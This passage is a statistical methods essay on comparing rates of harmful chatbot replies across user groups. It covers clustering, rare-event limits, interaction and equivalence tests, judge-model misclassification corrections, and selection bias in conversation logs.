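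*DelusionEval*, a test of how chatbots respond to people with delusions, illustrates clustering in data on actual harm. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm and cut them into overlapping excerpts of up to 20 messages. They gave the excerpts to older and newer models, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, and had a language model judge the new replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. The test uses 677 excerpts, and each participant contributed between 3 and 99 of them (median 34.5). All 21 excerpts for one of the most serious behaviours, helping a user to harm themselves, come from five people.

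At an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the 677 excerpts would be worth about 240 independent ones, even if all 18 people had contributed equally. As the number of excerpts per person grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling equal to the number of people divided by the correlation, which here is 360. If a comparison has too few harmful conversations, collecting more data can help, but beyond a certain point the data has to come from new users.

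Moore and colleagues accounted for the clustering with a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly draws participants at random from the 18, allowing repeats, and then draws conversations from each chosen participant. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. Delusional behaviour was 34.7 percentage points more common in GPT-4o than in the later GPT-5.4 (interval 27.7 to 41.6), based on 16 participants. For helping with violence or self-harm, the gap was 6.2 points (interval 0 to 15.2), based on only eight participants, and leaving out one of them could reduce it to 3.8. Comparing models on the same excerpts is easier than comparing user groups, because each participant serves as their own control. A comparison of teenagers with adults among the same 18 people would have been much less precise.

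If the log has user identifiers, an analyst can use the same bootstrap, resampling whole users within each group. The interval then reflects the actual clustering, so the analyst doesn't have to guess a correlation. But even this interval is unreliable if only a handful of users received harmful replies.

### Groups with few or no harmful conversations

The formulas above rely on the bell curve, which fits small counts poorly. They fail completely for a group with no harmful conversations, because they would require dividing by zero.

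The harm rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no harmful conversations. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent conversations would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit on the harm rate of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works within age and gender subgroups.

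Suppose the log has 3,000 conversations in Welsh, none of them harmful. The upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.10%, so Welsh speakers' harm rate could still equal the adults' rate in the running example. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the analyst would need 30,000 conversations, all harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before trusting a zero. The same question applies to the judge, which may miss harmful replies in Welsh. Because of clustering, the upper limit would also be much higher if the 3,000 conversations came from 40 people instead of 3,000.

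To compare two groups with small counts, an analyst can treat the total number of harmful conversations as fixed and use an exact test on how they are split between the groups. If the groups are the same size and have the same harm rate, each harmful conversation is equally likely to come from either. If there are five, the chance that all of them come from one particular group is 1 in 32. Doubling this to allow for either direction gives a p-value of 0.0625, which isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. Six out of six gives 0.031. With equal groups, a significant result therefore requires at least six harmful conversations, and if there are exactly six, they must all come from the same group.

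When groups differ greatly in size, the test can detect a higher harm rate in the smaller group more easily than a lower one. Suppose Welsh speakers account for 5% of the conversations in a log and have no harmful ones. If their harm rate matched everyone else's, each harmful conversation would have a 95% chance of coming from someone else. For the absence of harmful Welsh conversations to be statistically significant, 0.95 raised to the number of harmful conversations must be below 0.025. That requires at least 72 harmful conversations in the whole log. With fewer, the analyst can't conclude that Welsh speakers have a lower harm rate.

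Two harmful conversations can be enough to show that a group has a higher rate. If Welsh makes up 5% of conversations and the only two harmful ones in the log are both in Welsh, the chance of this under equal rates is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, and the p-value after doubling is 0.005. The result would no longer hold if one of the two conversations was mislabelled or if both came from the same user. An analyst who searched through twenty languages would also be more likely to find a pattern like this by chance.

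### Whether a safety fix helped both groups equally

A developer that changes its model to reduce harmful replies may want to know whether the change helped teenagers as much as adults. This is harder to establish than whether it helped users overall, because the analyst must measure the change in each group and then compare the two. Statisticians call this a test of interaction.

Suppose there are d harmful conversations in each of four cells: teenagers before the fix, teenagers after it, adults before and adults after. To estimate the overall effect, the analyst pools the groups and compares about 2d conversations before with 2d after, so the variance of the log ratio is 1/(2d) + 1/(2d), or 1/d. To compare the effects between groups, the analyst divides one group's before-and-after ratio by the other's. Each of the four counts then adds 1/d to the variance of the log ratio, for a total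 of 4/d.

Because the variance is four times as large, the analyst needs four times the sample to detect an effect of the same size on the logarithmic scale. *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain*, a clinical trial that looked for such differences between patients, cites the same multiplier. The required sample also grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a difference half as large as the overall effect requires sixteen times the sample needed for the overall effect. If about 200 harmful conversations are enough to detect that a fix changed the overall harm rate by a factor of 1.5, detecting that its effect differed between two groups by a factor of 1.5 requires about 800. Detecting a factor of 1.22, which is half as large on the logarithmic scale, requires about 3,100.

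Conversely, detecting a difference between groups that is twice as large as the overall effect takes no extra data. The higher variance multiplies the required sample by four, but the doubled effect divides it by four. *Design considerations in a clinical trial of a cognitive behavioural intervention* gives this as a rough rule for groups of equal size. The trial's planners treated their subgroup comparisons as a way to generate hypotheses. Differences that large are presumably uncommon, because the fix would have to do almost nothing for one group, or even harm it.

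Testing the fix separately in each group and comparing the results is a common shortcut, but it can mislead. Suppose harmful conversations fall from 200 to 150 among adults and from 200 to 165 among teenagers, with the same number of conversations before and after. The fall is significant for adults (p = 0.008) but not for teenagers (p = 0.07). This doesn't show that the fix worked only for adults, because a test of interaction, which compares the two falls directly, gives p = 0.53. The data are quite consistent with an equal benefit.

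Biswas and Lin warn against the same inference in their analysis of separate topics and logs, and *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends interaction tests over separate tests. Medical researchers have often ignored such advice. Reviews cited in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* found that 13% of trials reported a formal interaction test in 1985, 43% in 1997, 6% in 2000–2003 and 27% in 2005–2006.

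### Showing that two groups fare about the same

As we saw with the one-tenth log, a non-significant difference isn't evidence that two groups have equal harm rates. A developer that wants to reassure people about teenagers needs an equivalence test, which assumes that the groups' harm rates differ by at least a chosen margin unless there is strong evidence that the difference is smaller.

No finite sample can show that a ratio is exactly 1, so the analyst first chooses a margin within which differences are too small to matter. With a margin of a factor of 1.5, the groups count as equivalent if the true ratio lies between 0.67 (1/1.5) and 1.5. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a ratio of 1.5 or more and one to rule out 0.67 or less. Both tests reject at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

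To have 80% power when the true ratio is 1, the distance from 1 to the margin on the logarithmic scale must be at least 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors. The second number is larger than the usual 0.842 because both tests must pass, so each can have only a 10% chance of failing. For a margin of 1.5, whose logarithm is 0.405, the standard error can be at most 0.139. With equal counts in both groups, this requires about 104 harmful conversations per group, or 104,000 conversations per group at a harm rate of 0.10%. Requiring a 95% interval inside the margin raises the number to about 128 harmful conversations per group.

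Both figures assume that the groups have identical harm rates. If the true ratio were 1.2, it would still be well inside the margin but much closer to the upper limit, so the analyst would need about 250 harmful conversations per group.

If teenagers and adults both had a harm rate of 0.10%, the full log would yield about 100 harmful conversations from teenagers and 900 from adults, and the equivalence test would have about 97% power. The one-tenth log would yield about 10 and 90. Its 90% interval would extend by a factor of about 1.7 on each side of the estimate. That is too wide to fit inside the margin whatever the estimate, so the smaller log would be unlikely to show that the groups were alike.

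The choice of margin is a judgement about how serious the harm is. A 1.5-fold difference in harm rates may be tolerable for mildly rude replies but unacceptable for instructions for self-injury. The analyst should fix the margin before seeing the results, since one chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to cover the difference found.

### What a log of a given size can detect

Most analysts can't collect more conversations, so they need to start from the number they have and calculate the smallest detectable ratio between the groups' harm rates. The table gives this ratio for a log of one million independent conversations, at 5% two-sided significance and 80% power. The harm rate shown in the table is the larger group's, and the smaller group's rate is assumed to be higher. If the groups are equal in size, either can have the higher rate.

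| Harm rate | Smaller group is 50% of the log | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 0.1% | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.43 | 2.1 |
| 0.01% | 1.64 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The figures with one decimal place come from exact tests, because in those cells the smaller group would have ten or fewer harmful conversations if its harm rate matched the larger group's. The other figures come from the basic formula.

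The smallest detectable ratio depends mostly on the counts of harmful conversations, so the table also works for logs of other sizes. A log of 100,000 conversations with a harm rate of 1% has as many harmful ones as a log of a million with a rate of 0.1%, so its smallest detectable ratios are close to those in the second row. For clustered data, the analyst should divide the size of the log by the design effect before using the table. With a design effect of 1.45, a million conversations count as about 690,000, and the smallest detectable ratio at a harm rate of 0.1% and a group share of 5% rises from 1.43 to 1.53.

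Testing many groups also increases the number of conversations needed. An analyst who compares ten languages with English has ten chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by ten, which increases the required sample by about 70%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models that also calculates sample sizes, applies a somewhat less strict correction across all the comparisons made, including any the analyst might not report.

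A real log may reveal only large differences. If the GPT-4 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 109 of which have a flagged reply, were split evenly between two language groups, the smallest detectable ratio would be about 1.7. For a language with 5% of the GPT-4 conversations, it would be about 2.7, and higher if the same users wrote many of them.

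## Labelling harmful replies without distorting the comparison

The sample-size calculations assumed that the analyst knows which conversations are harmful. At two minutes per conversation, a person would need about 33,000 hours, or some 17 years of full-time work, to read and label a million of them. Analysts therefore usually rely on a judge, which is a language model or smaller classifier that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless. When harm is rare, even a very accurate judge can hide a real difference between two user groups or create a false one.

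Sensitivity and specificity measure a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged.

### How false alarms shrink a real difference

Suppose a group's true harm rate is p. Harmful conversations make up a share p of the total, and the judge flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Harmless conversations make up the other 1 − p, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. The share of conversations it flags, or apparent rate, is the sum of the two:

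apparent rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose two groups have true harm rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, and a judge catches every harmful conversation and has a specificity of 99.16%. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) measured that specificity in *Beyond Simulations* for a judge that looks for suicide risk and self-harm in conversations with a mental-health chatbot.

| Per 100,000 conversations | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
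|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, all flagged | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Harmless but flagged | 839 | 838 | 1.0 |
| All flagged | 939 | 1,038 | 1.11 |

The judge labels more than 99% of conversations correctly, yet the apparent ratio is 1.11 instead of 2. The gap between the groups is still about 0.1 percentage points, but the false alarms add a lot of random variation. As a result, the basic formula gives about 156,000 conversations per group for 80% power, compared with about 23,500 with perfect labels.

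Specificity matters a great deal because nearly all the conversations are harmless. At a harm rate of 0.1%, false alarms outnumber correct flags unless specificity exceeds 99.9%. The problem is milder for common outcomes but doesn't disappear. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example with true rates of 10% and 5%, where a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% lower the measured ratio from 2 to 1.46.

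Low sensitivity biases the comparison less than false alarms do, provided it is the same in both groups. A judge that caught half of all harmful conversations and raised no false alarms would find 50 of the 100 in group A and 100 of the 200 in group B, so the ratio would still be 2. The analyst would need about twice as many conversations to have the same statistical power. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulations in which imperfect but equal sensitivity caused almost no bias when specificity was perfect, while a specificity of 99% always pulled the estimates noticeably towards "no effect".

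### When the judge errs more on one group

Suppose both groups have a harm rate of 0.1%, but the judge's specificity is 99.16% for one and 98.5% for the other. The apparent rates are 0.94% and 1.60%, a gap of 0.66 percentage points, although the true rates are equal. With 100,000 conversations per group, the apparent ratio is 1.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.57 to 1.85. A larger log would narrow the interval around this wrong ratio, as it does with unequal selection.

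Unequal sensitivity can also hide a real difference between groups. If teenagers' true harm rate is 1.5 times the adults', and a judge with no false alarms catches 90% of the adults' harmful conversations but only 60% of the teenagers', the two groups' measured harm rates are equal.

### Measured differences between groups

Some of the largest measured gaps are between languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open moderation systems on hate-speech tests in eleven languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the test items. For each language, the researchers used about 140 hateful statements without slurs or profanity, and several hundred harmless statements that resemble hate, such as those that quote abuse to condemn it. The table gives the results for two of the systems, Qwen3Guard (the 8-billion-parameter version) and PolyGuard.

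| Language | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| German | 15.9% | 31.0% | 5.5% | 65.4% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

The harmless items were chosen to be difficult, so the false-alarm rates would be much lower in ordinary conversations. Both systems were also used outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot, and the researchers are affiliated with a company that builds competing technology. But the gaps in missed hate are too large to be due to chance. If Qwen3Guard missed harmful replies in a chatbot log as often as it missed hate in each language here, and raised no false alarms, English speakers would appear to receive harmful replies 2.5 times as often as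 Arabic speakers even if the true rates were equal.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge model's verdicts on actual chatbot replies with those of human annotators. The replies came from two other models, which government AI institutes had given the same kinds of risky prompts in ten languages. The judge model and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the reply opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, and the judge model labelled it acceptable. Most languages had few annotators, so some of the variation may come from the annotators rather than the judge model.

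A poor result in one language may also come from a few test items. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, had a native speaker review 320 of a judge's labels in each of five Indian languages. The labels recorded whether a model had refused a request. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four languages and 0.56 in Telugu. But four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so the judge may be more reliable in that language than the kappa suggests.

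Judges can also label the same sentence differently depending on whom it mentions. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) inserted each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants, into 325 hateful sentence templates and tested four language models on the results. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 95% on the full test. However, one model's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the other groups, and another's was 4.4 points higher. When the models missed a sentence, they often described it as personal dislike, although they classified the same words as group hatred when another group was mentioned. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

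Differences in false alarms mostly disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. The differences arose because the full test included reclaimed slurs for only some groups. Removing such differences in content from a chatbot log would be a mistake. If one group's harmless conversations contain more language that the judge tends to mislabel as harmful, that group will have more false alarms, even if the judge treats identical sentences the same way.

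For example, Sabadin and colleagues review 2019 research in which classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises more recent work finding that reward models, which score replies during a chatbot's training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in this dialect.

Not every test finds large gaps between languages. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) compared two judges with human reviewers on 3,840 replies in ten languages. Both judges agreed with the reviewers about 93% of the time on average, and agreement was fairly stable across languages. But overall agreement counts missed harm and false alarms together, and if 0.1% of replies are harmful, a 7% error rate is 70 times the harm rate. Analysts have to measure both kinds of error for the judge, groups and type of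 harm in their own study.

### Checking the judge in each group

Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a validation set. Many pool all users in this set and report one accuracy figure. That figure is an average weighted by group size, so it can't show whether the judge is more accurate for one group than another.

Suppose teenagers make up 5% of the pooled set, and the judge's specificity is 99.5% for adults and 93% for teenagers. Its pooled specificity is 99.2%, the same as if it had 99.2% specificity in both groups. But it wrongly flags harmless replies to teenagers 14 times as often as harmless replies to adults. If both groups had a true harm rate of 0.1%, the teenagers' apparent rate would be about twelve times the adults'. A bigger pooled set would give a more precise estimate of the average specificity but would not reveal the difference between the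 groups.

This could affect the comparison in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used a judge to sort companion chatbots' replies into seven categories and compared how often users with high and low psychological risk received each kind. Chu and colleagues checked the judge on 300 exchanges and reported its accuracy for each category. It found only 29% to 34% of the replies that pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere, depending on which of two human annotators it was compared with. They rightly call their rates for this category lower bounds, but two lower bounds don't give a reliable ratio. If the judge found 35% of these replies in one user group and 25% in the other, equal true rates would appear as a ratio of 1.4. Chu and colleagues describe their comparisons of user groups as exploratory.

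Reporting accuracy separately for each group helps only if each group has enough human-labelled conversations. An analyst needs about 4,200 harmless ones per group to detect the difference between specificities of 99.16% and 98.5% with 80% power. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, had 46 harmless items in English and 12 in an unidentified language. The system wrongly flagged 4 of the 46 and 2 of the 12, but the comparison had only about 11% power.

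When a study compares many groups, the best and worst will differ by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a judge had the same 10% error rate in each of ten languages, tests with 100 cases per language would show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst. They recommend about 200 cases per language to detect one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the others', and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. These numbers apply separately to harmful and harmless cases.

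Two hundred harmful cases are hard to find, because at a harm rate of 0.1% a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains one on average. A validation set of that size can measure specificity fairly well but sensitivity hardly at all. The judge in Stamatis and colleagues' audit caught all six relevant cases in a random sample of 600, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. The analyst can't estimate sensitivity from conversations that the judge has already flagged, because its sensitivity on those is 100% by construction.

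### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If an analyst knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the apparent-rate formula for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with a specificity of 99.16%, the formula turns the apparent rates of 0.94% and 1.04% back into 0.1% and 0.2%, a ratio of 2. In practice, the analyst has to estimate specificity, and tiny errors in the estimate change the result. With an estimate of 99.3%, the corrected ratio would be 1.4, and with 99.1% it would be 3.5. With 99.0%, group A would have a negative harm rate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the method often gives negative estimates, and some researchers replace these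 with zero. A corrected rate of zero may therefore mean only that the estimated false-alarm rate was slightly too high.

The correction can't show how many defects there were when a judge flags none, because there are no flags to reweight. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in commercial use that found only about a fifth of the defects in an AI agent's conversations and, in one set, flagged none.

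The method assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the validation set as in the log. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the share of harmful conversations can differ between the two. An analyst may therefore add harmful examples to the validation set to measure sensitivity, but they have to be as hard to recognise as the ones in the log. If they are mostly blatant, the estimated sensitivity will be too high.

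Lee and colleagues also give a variance formula that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. By this formula, measuring specificity accurately enough to detect a difference between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.2% in the example would take about 133,000 human-labelled harmless conversations per group, even with an unlimited log. Without a judge, people could detect the same difference by labelling 23,500 random conversations per group.

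An analyst can use fewer labels by applying one estimate of the judge's errors to both groups, but this assumes that the judge is equally accurate for each group, which may be false. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this approach on two language models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, because the judge was much worse at assessing that model's answers. Separate corrections gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate. The same algebra applies to comparisons between user groups.

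### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference instead measures the judge's average error, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of each group's conversations, and the analyst calculates how far the judge's rate in that sample exceeds the human rate. Subtracting this excess from the judge's rate in the rest of that group's log gives the corrected rate.

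Suppose reviewers label 10,000 random conversations from group A. The judge flagged 94 of them, but the reviewers find that only 10 are harmful, all of which the judge had flagged. The judge's rate is therefore too high by 84 in 10,000, or 0.84 percentage points. If it flagged 0.94% of the group's other conversations, the corrected harm rate is 0.10%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is unbiased if the labelled conversations are a random sample of those the analyst wants to describe. Unlike with Rogan–Gladen, the analyst can't add extra harmful cases without reweighting the sample. Under Chen and colleagues' variance formula, the example needs about 131,000 human labels per group, only slightly fewer than with Rogan–Gladen. The judge raises so many false alarms that its labels add more noise than information.

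A refined version, PPI++, lets the analyst give the judge less weight:

corrected rate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in rest of log − judge's rate in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best values in the example are only about 0.11 for group A and 0.19 for group B. These values reduce the requirement to about 19,700 labels per group, a sixth fewer than without a judge. PPI++ saves many more labels when harm is common or the judge rarely flags harmless replies.

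### Reviewing flagged and unflagged conversations

Reviewers can label far fewer conversations if they focus on those the judge has flagged. In 23,500 conversations per group, the judge in the example would flag about 221 from group A and 244 from group B. Reviewers who read all 465 would discard the false alarms and keep about 24 and 47 harmful conversations. This would restore the true ratio of 2 and the 80% power with about a hundredth of the labour of reading every conversation.

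This works because human review removes the false alarms, however unevenly the judge spreads them between groups. It doesn't recover harmful conversations that the judge missed. To look for those, reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged conversations from each group. The harm rate is then:

harm rate = flagged share × harmful share of flagged + unflagged share × harmful share of unflagged

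Reviewing the unflagged sample takes the most work. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations from a group and find no harm, the harm rate among all the group's unflagged conversations could still be up to 0.1% by the rule of three, so the judge could have missed as many harmful conversations in group A as it caught. Finding a single harmful conversation also changes the estimate a lot, because each conversation in a sample of 3,000 represents about eight in the log.

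| Method | Human labels per group | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| People label a random sample | 23,500 | Human labels are correct |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate for each group | 133,000 | Error rates in the validation set match those in the log |
| Prediction-powered inference | 131,000 | Labelled conversations are a random sample of the group's |
| PPI++ | 19,700 | Same as above |
| Review of all flagged conversations | 221 and 244, plus an unflagged sample | The judge misses equal shares of harm in both groups, or the unflagged sample shows how many it misses |

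All the figures are for distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, using the judge in the example. All but the first and last also assume an unlimited log.

Reviewers can use their time better by reading more of the unflagged conversations that the judge came close to flagging. An analyst can find these from the judge's scores, if it gives them, or by running the judge several times and looking for conversations it flags only once. The analyst then needs to weight each conversation to account for its chance of being reviewed. Reviewers must still read some of the lowest-scoring conversations, because a judge that works poorly in a language may give harmful replies in that language very low scores.

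If the unflagged sample is too small to show whether the judge is equally sensitive in both groups, the analyst can calculate how large a difference in sensitivity would change the conclusion. Suppose that, after reviewers have removed the false alarms, group B's measured harm rate is twice group A's. The true rates would be equal only if the judge caught twice as large a share of group B's harmful conversations as of group A's. Such a difference is implausible for two age groups writing similar English, but Qwen3Guard's results for English and Arabic differ by more than a factor of two.

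All these methods treat human labels as correct, but human errors can differ between groups too. In the French part of Sabadin and colleagues' test, native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless look-alikes as hateful. In the 2019 dialect research, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect, so hiding every clue about the user may make labels less fair. Reviewers should know the language or dialect well, and at least two should label each conversation independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. The analyst can then report how often reviewers disagree in each group. If they disagree often in only one group, the definition of harm may not be working equally well in both.

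## Checking whether the log selects groups unequally

Even with correct labels, a log can give a misleading comparison if it over-represents harmful conversations from one group. In the earlier example, worried parents forwarded alarming teenage chats to whoever compiled the log, so the log showed a ratio of 1.5 between two groups whose true harm rates were the same. An analyst can calculate how much a given pattern of selection would distort the ratio, but can rarely measure the selection itself.

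### How selection changes the rate ratio

Suppose each harmless conversation from a user group enters the log with probability s, and each harmful one with probability k × s. We call k the group's selection ratio. In the example, k was 1.5 for teenagers and 1 for adults.

If the group has N conversations and a true harm rate of p, the log receives about ksNp harmful conversations and sN(1 − p) harmless ones. The harm rate in the log is therefore:

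observed rate = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

The probability s cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether the log contains a large or a small share of the group's conversations. When harm is rare, the denominator is close to 1 and the observed rate is about kp. Dividing one group's observed rate by the other's gives:

observed ratio ≈ true ratio × (k₁ ÷ k₂)

A log can contain far too many teenagers and far too many harmful conversations and still give the right ratio between the groups' harm rates. If the selection ratio is 3 in both groups, true rates of 0.15% and 0.10% will appear as about 0.45% and 0.30%, and their ratio will still be 1.5. But the gap triples from 0.05 to about 0.15 percentage points, so reporting "0.15 points more harm among teenagers" would greatly overstate the difference.

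Equal selection cancels out less completely when the harm is common. With a selection ratio of 3 in both groups, true rates of 30% and 20% would appear as 56% and 43%, and the ratio between them would fall from 1.5 to 1.31. For common harms, such as excessive flattery, the odds ratio is safer. It is the number of harmful conversations per harmless one in one group, divided by the corresponding number in the other group. In this example it is 1.71 both before and after selection.

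A selection ratio affects the comparison in the same way as the judge's sensitivity, because both determine what share of a group's harmful conversations the analyst counts. An analyst can estimate sensitivity by having people label more of the log, but labelling can't show how many harmful conversations never entered the log.

### Why more data makes the error worse

Suppose again that both groups have a harm rate of 0.10%, with selection ratios of 1.5 for teenagers and 1 for adults. The rates in the log are then 0.15% and 0.10%, the same as in the earlier sample-size calculation, so a significance test will give the same results as it would for a real 1.5-fold difference. With the 78,400 conversations per group from that calculation, the test has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference even though the groups' true harm rates are equal.

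| Conversations per group | Chance of a false alarm with equal selection | Chance with selection ratios of 1.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 5% | 17% |
| 78,400 | 5% | 80% |
| 200,000 | 5% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | almost 100% |

Unequal selection can also hide a real difference. If teenagers' true harm rate is 1.5 times the adults', but teenagers delete embarrassing chats so often that their harmful conversations are only two-thirds as likely as their harmless ones to enter the log, the two groups' rates will look alike. With a large log, the groups would then pass the equivalence test described earlier, and the developer would wrongly reassure parents.

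Selection distorts the ratio only if it depends on both the harm and the group. People who post chatbot conversations online may favour appalling answers, but this doesn't bias a comparison of French and German speakers if both groups do so to the same degree. WildChat's visitors consented before they chatted, so they couldn't base their decision on a reply. But people could still have avoided the site because of what they planned to discuss. If people in distress avoided it more in one country than in another, the first country would have a lower selection ratio for conversations about self-harm.

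### Meng's identity

Selecting groups equally does not protect an estimate of a single group's harm rate from selection error. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for the error in any average calculated from part of a population, however that part was chosen.

Give every conversation in the population two labels. R is 1 if the conversation is in the log and 0 if it isn't, and G is 1 if the conversation is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Let f be the fraction of the population in the log. The log's harm rate minus the population's harm rate then equals the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these in gives:

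error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome G. The middle term shrinks as the log covers more of the population. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between being harmful and being in the log. In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and typically differs from zero by about 1/√N, where N is the population size.

Suppose a chatbot has had a billion conversations, 0.1% of them harmful, and the log contains a million conversations. If the selection ratio is 1.5, the log's harm rate will be about 0.15%, an error of 0.05 percentage points. The middle term is √999, or 31.6, and σ is 0.0316. Their product is almost 1, so ρ is about equal to the error, 0.0005.

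A correlation of 0.0005 would be negligible in most research, but it is about 16 times what a random sample from a billion conversations typically produces. To show the cost, Meng calculates an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. For a large population it is approximately:

effective sample size ≈ f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²)

In the example, a million logged conversations give as accurate a harm rate as about 4,000 random ones, which would contain four harmful conversations on average.

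A selection ratio of k makes the measured rate wrong by a proportion of about k − 1. A random sample with a typical error of that size contains about 1/(k − 1)² harmful conversations. A log with a selection ratio of 1.1 is therefore no more accurate than a random sample containing about 100 harmful conversations. That number falls to about four at a ratio of 1.5 and one at a ratio of 2.

Collecting more conversations in the same way hardly helps. With 10,000 conversations, the effective sample size would be about 2,500, because chance adds to the error from selection. A million conversations would raise it only to 4,000, but would make the confidence interval ten times narrower. In the smaller log, the true rate is about 1.3 standard errors from the estimate, so a 95% interval would often include it. In the larger log, it is 13 standard errors away, so the interval, which runs from 0.142%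 to 0.158%, excludes it.

Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies Meng's framework to a poll on the 2024 US presidential election. It derives the same pattern for close races, where the error, measured in apparent standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size if the sampled fraction and the data defect correlation stay constant.

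Unlike Meng's measure, the effective sample size in the earlier discussion of clustering does not account for selection bias. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between Meng's measure and the conventional one, which accounts for the extra variance from unequal weights but ignores any remaining selection bias. An analyst could correctly report that a log of a million conversations has an effective sample size of 690,000 after allowing for repeat users, even though its overall harm rate is no more accurate than one from 4,000 randomly sampled conversations.

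A dataset's size helps once it covers most of the population. Meng compares a 1% survey with a 60% response rate to an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. The administrative data give the more accurate average unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. A provider that analysed nearly all its traffic might benefit from this, but a log of one conversation in every thousand covers too little to benefit. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) warns that even a small bias is very hard to overcome with a large dataset that falls well short of the whole population.

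### What happened with vaccine surveys

Researchers can't calculate the data defect correlation from the sample alone, because R is 1 for everything in it. They also need the true average from another source. Meng used the 2016 US presidential election result to check a large voter survey, and found a correlation of about −0.005 for reporting a plan to vote for Donald Trump. At that level, 2.3 million responses would give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 random responses.

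Covid-19 vaccination provided another such check, because governments counted the doses. Bradley and colleagues compared official US figures for 2021 with a survey that recruited people through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that the survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was less than 10. An Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people came close to the official figures. Its organisers had worked to make the sample representative, and gave tablets with internet access to people who were offline.

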